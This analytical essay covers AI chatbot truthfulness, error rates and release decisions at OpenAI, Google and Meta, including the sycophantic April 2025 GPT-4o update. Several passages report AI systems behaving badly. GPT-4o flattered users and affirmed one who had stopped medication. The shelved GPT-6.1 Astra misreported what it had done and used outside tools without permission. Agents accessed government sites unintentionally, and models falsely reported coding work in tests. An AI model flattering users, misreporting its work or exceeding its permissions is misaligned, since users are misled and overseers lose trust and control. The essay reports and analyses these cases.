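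Careful graders can disagree. Agnoli and colleagues used Oumi's checking model to decide whether cited pages supported statements in the Overviews. In a sample of 100 statements, the model classified 54% as supported and human coders 67%. Commercial interests may affect the choice of questions more than the grading. NewsGuard, for example, invites readers of its audits to contact it about working together, and alarming results are better advertising for it.

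### From an error rate to a number of wrong answers

A small error rate can still produce a huge number of errors. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, or roughly 570 million an hour. TechSpot multiplied this by an error rate of about one in ten to get more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. But that assumes an Overview on every search, whereas Xu and colleagues saw one on only 13.7% of trending searches. With that share and the 9% error rate from February, the calculation becomes

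570 million × 0.137 × 0.09 ≈ 7 million wrong answers an hour

This is about an eighth of the published figure, but still around 170 million a day. Both percentages are uncertain. Half of the trending searches were about sports, and Overviews appeared on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. If Overviews appeared on half of all searches, the total would be about 26 million an hour. If they appeared on the original 13.7% but were wrong only 1% of the time on ordinary searches, the total would be under a million an hour.

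Most of these errors probably do little harm. In Oumi's test, one Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Even in the voting test, fewer than half of the wrong or outdated answers could have misled a voter. The total also includes errors that people would have seen anyway. In NPR's propaganda test, the relevant links on the first page of search results offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases (15%), about twice the chatbots' failure rate. The AI summaries above the links did worse than the links, mainly because those from Microsoft's Bing failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. Google's summaries were mostly right, but Google still objected that the queries were rare and that many of the responses marked as failures had given useful context. Microsoft advised users to check the sources.

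## Case reports: how release decisions were made

Outsiders can't tell from a model's error rate whether the developer knew about the errors before release, or why it went ahead anyway. To find out, they depend on a handful of cases in which a company explained itself or its employees talked to reporters. A well-documented case can show how a pleasing but less truthful model got past a company's checks, and sometimes who allowed it. How often this happens is hard to estimate from such cases, because most become public only after something has gone badly wrong.

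A company can see all its test results, but it chooses which to publish in its account of a release. Anonymous employees quoted in news reports can fill in what the company left out, but each saw only part of the decision, and some may be describing an argument they lost. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the most useful case because both kinds of evidence exist for it.

### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

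OpenAI published its postmortem on 2 May 2025, a week after the release. By then it had issued five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For an update, engineers often tested many small post-training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The April version changed how the model used user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of these changes was the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

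Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and only the combination seems to have weakened the primary reward signal. As an invented example of how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Which reply earns the higher total reward depends on how much weight the ratings get.

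| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each raise the weight by ten percentage points from 20%, the honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, so testing them separately shows no problem. Together they raise the weight to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and not every change would have worked this way. For example, OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence of a broad effect.

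Most of OpenAI's checks favoured the combined model. Its results on fixed sets of questions, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who chat with each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy.

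OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, even though its published rules for model behaviour prohibited sycophancy. Staff were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model could pass all of them and still praise an ordinary user's bad idea.

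The company acted on the favourable numbers rather than its testers' impressions, a decision it has since described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Altman posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, as Fortune reported.

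### Other explanations of what went wrong

OpenAI's posts and staff gave more than one cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several of their explanations. In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for the model's behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used that feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, pointed instead to the standing instructions, which he said had unintended effects at launch.

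These explanations are compatible, since bad instructions could have exaggerated a fault that training had already caused. But they call for different remedies, because a company can rewrite instructions in an hour, while fixing faulty reward signals requires new training. OpenAI could separate their effects by retraining the model without the thumbs signal and comparing the results. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes as of July 2025.

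The brief also suggests that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards before the update. It cites departures from the company's safety teams and a *Financial Times* report, published two weeks before the release, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. Weaker safeguards may have made mistakes more likely in general, but they explain this one less well, because OpenAI's testers did notice something and the company released the model anyway. More testing time would have helped only if it had produced evidence that managers took as seriously as the A/B test.

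### What employees told *The New York Times*

Seven months later, the news investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported much of what the postmortem had left out. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom had the company's approval to speak, while others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

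Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. The decision was controversial among researchers, who didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's postmortem lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but the only reason it gives for the decision is that users liked the model. The return rate matters because it is more closely tied to revenue than a thumbs-up is. Hannah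 Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the return rate as a measure of usefulness, saying that people return when ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but people may also return because the model praises them.

The two accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The article puts this before the release. If that order is right, OpenAI's managers had a specific warning rather than only a vague sense that the tone was off, though they had no measurement to back it up. The Slack messages would settle the question, but they are not public.

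A test for sycophancy was technically possible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022, and some experts were astonished that OpenAI didn't have its own. According to the employees, OpenAI was working on such tests in April 2025 but had not finished them.

### Why users liked the update and then mocked it

The A/B test had suggested that people would welcome HH, but complaints began as soon as everyone had it. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law cites a more worrying example, in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth".

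The test may have measured the average user's reaction correctly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated the update, and a small group can embarrass a company by sharing screenshots even if most people click thumbs-up. A/B tests collect only private reactions, and someone may enjoy a compliment in private even though anyone who saw the same compliment given to a ridiculous idea could tell that it was worthless.

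A/B tests are also poor at detecting rare harms. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a hypothetical A/B test with 10,000 users per version, that would be about seven people in each group. If a new model raised the number to ten or eleven, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance, but a rise in the share of users returning daily from 50% to 53% would be easy to detect. OpenAI's own A/B test could not have counted these cases anyway, because the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

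### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, which employees called GG, and described GG's responses as "more balanced". Altman had admitted in a post that the last couple of updates had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG.

OpenAI went back to GG to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding over earlier versions. This decision shows more about the company's priorities than the release of HH does. OpenAI could blame the release of HH on a missing test, but before it restored GG, its chief executive had said publicly that recent versions flattered too much, so the company accepted some sycophancy in return for capability.

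OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for not returning to a much older version. A model that makes fewer coding errors is more truthful in that respect, and going back would have restored the older version's mistakes. OpenAI has not published figures that would let anyone compare the two losses. GG attracted far less public ridicule than HH, which fits the economic argument that reputation protects users mainly from faults they notice.

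GPT-4o remained the default until August. *The New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The chatbot sometimes fed delusions, telling one accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. The cases can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, since hundreds of millions of people used it and some would have become ill anyway. They also don't separate GG's effect from that of other versions.

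### After the rollback

In its postmortem OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, to give more weight to staff members' impressions, and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. The company conceded that it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. (Altman had, however, posted on the day of the release that the update improved "both intelligence and personality".)

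GPT-4o's replacement, GPT-5, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Researchers at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users disliked it because it seemed colder and they felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier. Users could now choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

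That month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told *The New York Times* that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so that meant adding at least ten million.

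OpenAI could have met its target for daily users without flattering them, for example by making the chatbot faster or cheaper. But Turley's message linked the company's commercial problem to the model it had made less agreeable, which gave the staff who set the model's tone a reason to make it more agreeable. No published evidence shows what they did in response, or whether OpenAI reached the 5% target.

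### What the "code red" memo asked for

Altman went further and declared a "code red" on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 to considerable praise. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, puts Gemini's audience at 650 million monthly users in October, compared with 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT.

OpenAI did not publish the memo, so its contents are known from leaks. The *Wall Street Journal* account, as summarized in Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*, lists faster and more reliable answers, more personalization, and the ability to answer a wider range of questions. Altman also postponed work on advertising, health and shopping agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) adds that he called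 for a "surge" without specifying exactly which fixes should come first.

A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the memo had also told staff to improve ChatGPT by making better use of signals from users. Such signals can include the thumbs ratings that OpenAI had blamed in part for the April update. OpenAI could use ratings to find faults such as wrong answers without giving the ratings more weight as a reward, and it had already promised to test for sycophancy, so the instruction did not necessarily mean that it would repeat the mistake. But the company was under pressure to keep its users, and it was asking for more from the same kind of data seven months after finding that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

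The other aims could affect truthfulness in either direction. "Reliability" might mean fewer false statements or fewer outages. A chatbot can answer a wider range of questions by knowing more, refusing fewer harmless requests, or guessing more readily. Answering faster can mean checking less. In the same month, OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to its slower reasoning model, which made fewer factual errors. That decision fits the memo, though no published document links them.

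OpenAI's public statements were vaguer. Turley posted that the company wanted ChatGPT to "feel even more intuitive and personal". Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, spoke of faster improvement in the models' "focus areas" at a conference.

The memo suggests that revenue doesn't explain every decision, since Altman delayed advertising, a new source of income, to work on the chatbot's quality. A company that needs investors may care more about staying ahead of Google than about this year's sales. How this affects truthfulness depends on whether users can tell a more accurate chatbot from a more agreeable one.

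### Galactica and Bard

Other companies have also released models despite warnings. In November 2022 Meta put a demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, online. Meta offered it as a tool for summarizing research and writing scientific articles. The website warned that the model could hallucinate. Scientists soon used it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space and references to papers that didn't exist. Meta took the demonstration down within three days. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, complained that people had misused it.

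ChatGPT appeared less than two weeks after Meta withdrew the Galactica demo. It also invented references, yet it became the fastest-growing consumer product in history. Galactica's audience consisted largely of experts who could spot a false reference in their own field and had reason to resent it. Meta had also promised them scientific knowledge, while OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a general assistant for tasks such as writing poems and emails. False statements hurt Meta more because its users noticed them and because they defeated the product's purpose. Meta has not published an account of its decision, so this explanation is an inference from the outcome.

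Google had a chatbot in 2022 but initially held off releasing it. In a 2025 interview that Goldman quotes, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues at that time" and that people would not have been okay with Google putting out such a product. This is what the theory of reputation predicts, since Google had a trusted search engine to protect, while OpenAI was hardly known to the public. However, Pichai was speaking three years later, and caution makes Google look better than slowness would.

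ChatGPT's success led Google to stop waiting, declare its own "code red" and announce its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard falsely said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken it in 2004. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors were probably also reacting to Microsoft's presentation of a rival chatbot the same week, so the whole loss can't be attributed to Bard's error.

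Google opened Bard to the public in March. The following month, Bloomberg reported that one tester had called Bard "a pathological liar", citing internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Reviewers had submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard wasn't ready, and according to Bloomberg the head of AI governance overruled them. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had added further risks to the evaluation and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with disclaimers. The accounts differ on her role, but in both, people above the reviewers went ahead despite their warning.

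Bard's errors didn't do Google lasting harm. Goldman recalls that Google's AI Overviews later included advice to eat glue and rocks, yet Gemini had hundreds of millions of users by 2025. Google's managers could reasonably have concluded that releasing a product late was riskier than releasing one that made errors.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model that was nearly ready. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Zeff (2026) reported the decision for *The Wall Street Journal* in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, after interviewing Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

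The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Jain said it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

The dishonesty is a failure of truthfulness, although it differs from getting a birthday wrong. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a fault and test the result. If the agent skips the test and reports that it passed, the programmer may release broken software. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) points out that someone who delegates work also needs a reliable account of what the agent did. A false account is hard to detect because people delegate to avoid watching each step.

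The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise, 16 months earlier, to let deception block a launch. With HH, the company had to weigh testers' misgivings against favourable A/B test results, whereas this time the tests themselves gave bad results. But it isn't clear that dishonesty alone would have stopped the release. The model had also failed to stay within its instructions, after a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue. OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had accessed American and Australian government websites in ways it had not intended, although IANS notes that nothing links those incidents to GPT-6.1 Astra.

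Commercial interest may have favoured the same decision. Companies pay for agents that do work on their behalf, and they would have good reason to leave a supplier whose agent lied about that work or exceeded its authority. Waiting also cost OpenAI fairly little, because its customers already had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, less than seven weeks after the start of October. The case would be stronger evidence that truthfulness can outweigh sales if the delay had left OpenAI behind its rivals for a year.

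There is also less public evidence than for GPT-4o. The reports rely mainly on Jain, who speaks for the company, so they are closer to a company account than to the investigation by *The New York Times*. They don't show whether anyone argued for releasing the model or, if so, who.

### Comparing the decisions

| Model | Warning before the decision | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Meta's own notice that the model could hallucinate | Released it and withdrew the demonstration within three days |
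| Bard, 2023 | Reviewers' written risk evaluation | Released it as an experiment |
| GPT-4o (HH), 2025 | Testers' impressions | Released it and began withdrawing it four days later |
| GPT-4o (GG), 2025 | Altman's remark that recent updates were too sycophantic | Restored it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | Did not release it |

OpenAI held back one model when its own tests counted against it, but released another when the only evidence against it was people's impressions. This suggests that developers are more likely to act on a fault they have measured, which is a good argument for having a sycophancy test. But senior leaders at Google went ahead despite a written warning from reviewers. A warning also needs authority, either from a rule that a failed test stops the launch or from a decision-maker who takes it seriously. In most of these cases, it is hard to tell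 who made the final decision. Turley oversaw the April update, for instance, but neither OpenAI nor *The New York Times* names the person who approved it.

Five decisions are far too few to estimate how often developers put popularity ahead of truth, and they aren't a random sample. The public learned about HH because users mocked it. If testers had similar doubts about an earlier GPT-4o update that nobody mocked, outsiders would probably never have heard about those doubts. Altman's remark implies that at least two of the updates were too sycophantic, but it doesn't show what the staff knew about each. Decisions to hold a model back are even easier to miss. The public knows about Google's restraint in 2022 partly because Pichai chose to talk about it.

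Companies in a similar commercial position can also decide differently. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models after finding that Astra might have dangerous cybersecurity abilities. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were under the same financial pressure because they were preparing to sell shares to the public, but their risks may have differed, since each was judging its own models and safeguards. The disagreement was about cybersecurity, and there is no comparably documented case in which Anthropic had to choose between a model that users preferred and a more truthful one.

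## Company documents: what developers say about errors

Developers publish two main kinds of document about their models' errors. Behaviour guidelines set out how a model should answer, and system cards report how it did on the company's own tests. Companies write both with customers, regulators and critics in mind, so the documents are better evidence of the priorities a company wants to be known for than of how its models behave. But the guidelines can also change the models. OpenAI trains its models on many examples of how its guidelines apply in practice, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so editing the guidelines can change ChatGPT's answers.

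### Rules for uncertainty and disagreement

OpenAI published the first version of its guidelines, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it several times. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. The goals in the Spec's preamble are to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm, and maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". The last goal openly concerns the company's own interests, since regulators and the public could make it hard for OpenAI to do business. OpenAI says it doesn't intend the preamble as a direct instruction to the model.

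Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours in the first version of the Spec. Under that heading, OpenAI ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking improves on accuracy scoring, which treats a wrong answer the same as no answer.

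But the ranking doesn't fix how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. If a right answer is worth 1 and an abstention 0, penalties of 0.1 and 9 for a wrong answer are both consistent with the ranking. A model should answer when it is more than about 9% confident under the first penalty, but only when it is more than 90% confident under the second. A model that guesses at almost everything and one that rarely risks an answer could therefore both follow the ranking. The staff who set the reward signals have to choose the penalty, and they don't publish it.

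OpenAI's position on disagreeing with users has changed. An earlier list of defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the preferred reply was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. A model following that advice would leave a false belief uncorrected to avoid an argument. Later versions prohibited sycophancy and covered false premises.

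OpenAI tests how closely its models follow the Model Spec instead of assuming that they do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents these tests and calls the Spec a "north star". Some of its rules are defaults, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains that users or developers can override many of them because no default suits everybody. The document is therefore a weaker guide to products that other businesses build on OpenAI's models than to ChatGPT.

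Other developers emphasize different things. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out even white lies and says the model should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". By that standard, Claude shouldn't tell the owner of the dead dog that a vet could have done nothing. Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app are narrower. They prohibit inaccurate answers that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, so they don't cover an invented birthday. In 2025, xAI's published standing instructions for Grok told the model to seek the truth and not to defer blindly to mainstream authorities or media. These instructions concern whom to believe more than when to abstain. None of these documents states how confident a model should be before it answers.

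The differences partly match the companies' benchmark results, since Anthropic's models have tended to guess less than their rivals. But they already did so in 2025, before Anthropic published this constitution, so the document may describe an existing practice.

### What the system cards count

OpenAI disclosed more about factual errors in August 2026 than it did four weeks later. For the August card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), it used three sets of prompts and had a language model with web access look for errors in the answers. OpenAI reported the share of individual claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one error.

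The GPT-6 Astra card has a single hallucination test, based on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The card no longer includes the fact-heavy conversations or the difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, and OpenAI no longer reports the share of claims that are wrong. In October, the test on flagged conversations was again the only hallucination test in the contents lists of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

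*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists wrong answers (12.1%) and "unsure" answers (55.2%) separately for a test of factual questions in several languages. If the remaining answers were right, the model's accuracy was about 33%, its net score 21 and its hallucination rate 18%. The summary calls the model "well-calibrated" on this evidence, but a high abstention rate alone doesn't show good calibration.

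| System card | Test material | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Fact-heavy conversations; flagged conversations; medical, legal and financial prompts | Wrong claims; responses with any error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged conversations | Responses with any error; responses that repeat the flagged error |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Factual questions in several languages; questions with false premises; pressure to contradict its own beliefs | Wrong and "unsure" answers separately, on the factual questions |

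The questions with false premises directly test whether a model corrects its user. Mythos Preview responded to them honestly 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures can't be compared with those in its earlier cards.

OpenAI's hallucination measures don't show how often a model abstains, so a model could improve its result either by knowing more or by answering fewer questions. Independent scores can show the difference. The news site Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4 answered roughly 50% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience and had a hallucination rate of about 89%, which is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 45 questions in 100 and abstained on only five or six.

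OpenAI also doesn't say in the hallucination section of the Astra card whether the models could search the web. This matters because search greatly reduced false claims in the company's 2025 tests.

### Errors that users flagged

Testing a model on conversations in which users flagged errors has the advantage of focusing on mistakes that bothered somebody. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that the absolute error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

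The comparison may also favour the newer model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, but on different ones. If the test includes only prompts on which the old model failed, the old model will do terribly and the new one quite well, although they are equally accurate overall. The size of this bias depends on what share of the flagged conversations came from older models rather than GPT-5.6 Sol.

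People can flag only the errors they notice. A user may catch a film's wrong release date but miss a wrong drug interaction, so the test probably includes too few of the errors that economic theory predicts developers will neglect. The medical, legal and financial prompts in the August card partly made up for this, because OpenAI chose them by subject and didn't rely on users to find the mistakes.

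A further difficulty is that long responses contain more claims and therefore more opportunities for error. If 2% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a response with n claims contains at least one is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The share of responses with errors is 30% for responses with 18 claims and 18% for those with 10. A developer could therefore cut this share by 40% by shortening its answers, without making any claim more reliable.

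This may have helped GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, its responses averaged 977 characters and scored 53.2, compared with 1,764 characters and 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that the shorter answers covered fewer of the details that the graders looked for. If its answers to flagged conversations were similarly short, it improved there partly by being less useful. This explanation doesn't work for Astra, whose health answers were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's and scored slightly higher.

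OpenAI adjusts its health scores for length because long answers can inflate them. It describes no such adjustment for hallucination rates, where short answers have the advantage. Publishing both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses that contain errors, as OpenAI did in August, would let readers see the effect of length.

### One model, two error rates

The choice between these two measures can change how reliable a model seems. In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 along with its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. Aigazine reported the error figures for the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 and two predecessors. OpenAI had tested all three on prompts meant to resemble real conversations.

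| | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

An advertiser could truthfully say that more than 99% of GPT-5.2's claims are accurate, and a critic that one response in 17 contains a major error. The critic's figure is more useful to someone who acts on whole answers, such as a patient following a list of instructions, while the advertiser's is closer to what someone looking up a single fact needs.

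The size of the reported improvement also depends on which older model is used for comparison. The new model made 47% fewer wrong claims than GPT-5.1 and gave 34% fewer responses with major errors. Compared with GPT-5, the reductions were 27% and 21%, because errors had risen between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A company that always compares a new model with the previous one can therefore report a larger improvement when the previous release was bad.

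Readers also can't build a reliable record by copying one figure from each card. In its August 2025 card, OpenAI reported major errors in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking, the slower GPT-5 model, but the December figures give 7.3% for the same model. The tests probably used different prompts or grading. OpenAI warns in several cards that such details change, and it rightly retests older models when it publishes a new comparison.

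### Tracing two figures from 2026

Secondary reports often simplify OpenAI's numbers. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026), an article on the August 2026 ChatGPT update, begins by reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol made about 68% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. It later explains that 68% is the fall in responses containing at least one error, not the fall in errors. OpenAI's system card gives roughly 60%, so the higher figure may come from one set of prompts or from the response measure alone. The update also made Sol's answers shorter and more direct, which by itself would reduce the share of responses with errors.

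The figure for GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page for the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* and found that the scores changed during the launch. Astra's rate was 4.2% on the afternoon of 3 September, 2% by 5:20 p.m. and 4.2% again the next day. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

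For a few hours, Astra seemed to hallucinate almost five times less often than Sol, compared with about three times less often in the original figures. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers represented its best estimate. That is plausible, and not every change on the page favoured OpenAI, since two Anthropic models' scores on a health test went up. But if a result can vary by two points either way, a score of 4.2% could mean anything from about 2% to 6%. Astra would still be well ahead of Sol, but the decimal place suggests more precision than the test has.

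Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes are common because the model and test settings are still shifting in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does something like this in the dated change log of its system card. On 22 September, for example, it corrected Astra's health scores after finding a misconfigured test.

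A more basic problem is that the 4.2% probably measures misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, rather than false statements about the world. OpenAI lists the benchmark under alignment, and the accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims. The text also reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its abilities in one evaluation, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. On such a test, a model might make an error by claiming to have set a reminder when it has no way to do so.

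That kind of honesty matters to anyone who relies on an agent, but it is little evidence of whether Astra knows a birthday or a drug dose. This 4.2% also isn't comparable with the 4% that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored on AA-Omniscience, although both are called hallucination. The system card doesn't settle the question. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that it contained "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

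### Warnings under the text box

Users are much more likely to see the short notice on a chatbot's screen than a system card. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all carried a line telling users that the chatbot can make mistakes and that they should check its answers. A developer loses almost nothing by showing this notice, and unlike an abstention, it doesn't deprive the user of an answer.

However, the same notice appears under right and wrong answers, so it can't help a user decide which to check. Someone who took it literally would have to check everything, and would then have little reason to ask the chatbot. Even hedges and marks on individual words had mixed results in experiments, and a permanent notice gives users less information than those do.

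Developers also send a different message when they are selling. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, gives factuality its own heading, between professional work and coding, and describes Astra's performance in it as state of the art. This suggests that OpenAI expects customers to pay for truthfulness. It also means that users are told to check the answers of a model presented to buyers as highly factual.

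### When an advertised error rate is disputed

The theory that good sellers will disclose their quality assumes that they can't misreport it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

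The two sides settled in September 2024, so no court decided whether the rate was false. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that if it advertised such measures, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor support them.

The hospitals would have struggled to check Pieces' error rate themselves. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, somebody would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. They would also need to know what Pieces meant by "severe", because a company can lower such a rate by classifying more of its errors as minor. The settlement was therefore right to demand definitions and methods. OpenAI's 4.2% figure would benefit from the same disclosures because readers have to infer what it means, although nobody has shown that it is false.

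The settlement covered one company and one kind of claim, and developers can easily avoid similar trouble by not advertising an error rate. General pressure for openness has not stopped companies from publishing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating of how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition. The index gives credit for disclosure regardless of results, so a developer can't blame a low score on its models' errors.

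### Whether disclosure changes what companies release

OpenAI's recent cards include unfavourable results. In August 2026 the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm. It released the model anyway, explaining that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. This case concerned safety, not factual errors, but it shows that OpenAI can publish an unfavourable result and still release the model.

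Honesty about completed work is closer to the subject. On a test that gave models a task requiring web search when the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra did. On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports, Sol's rate of misrepresentation was four times Astra's. (OpenAI ran both tests at the highest reasoning effort, without the standing instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products.)

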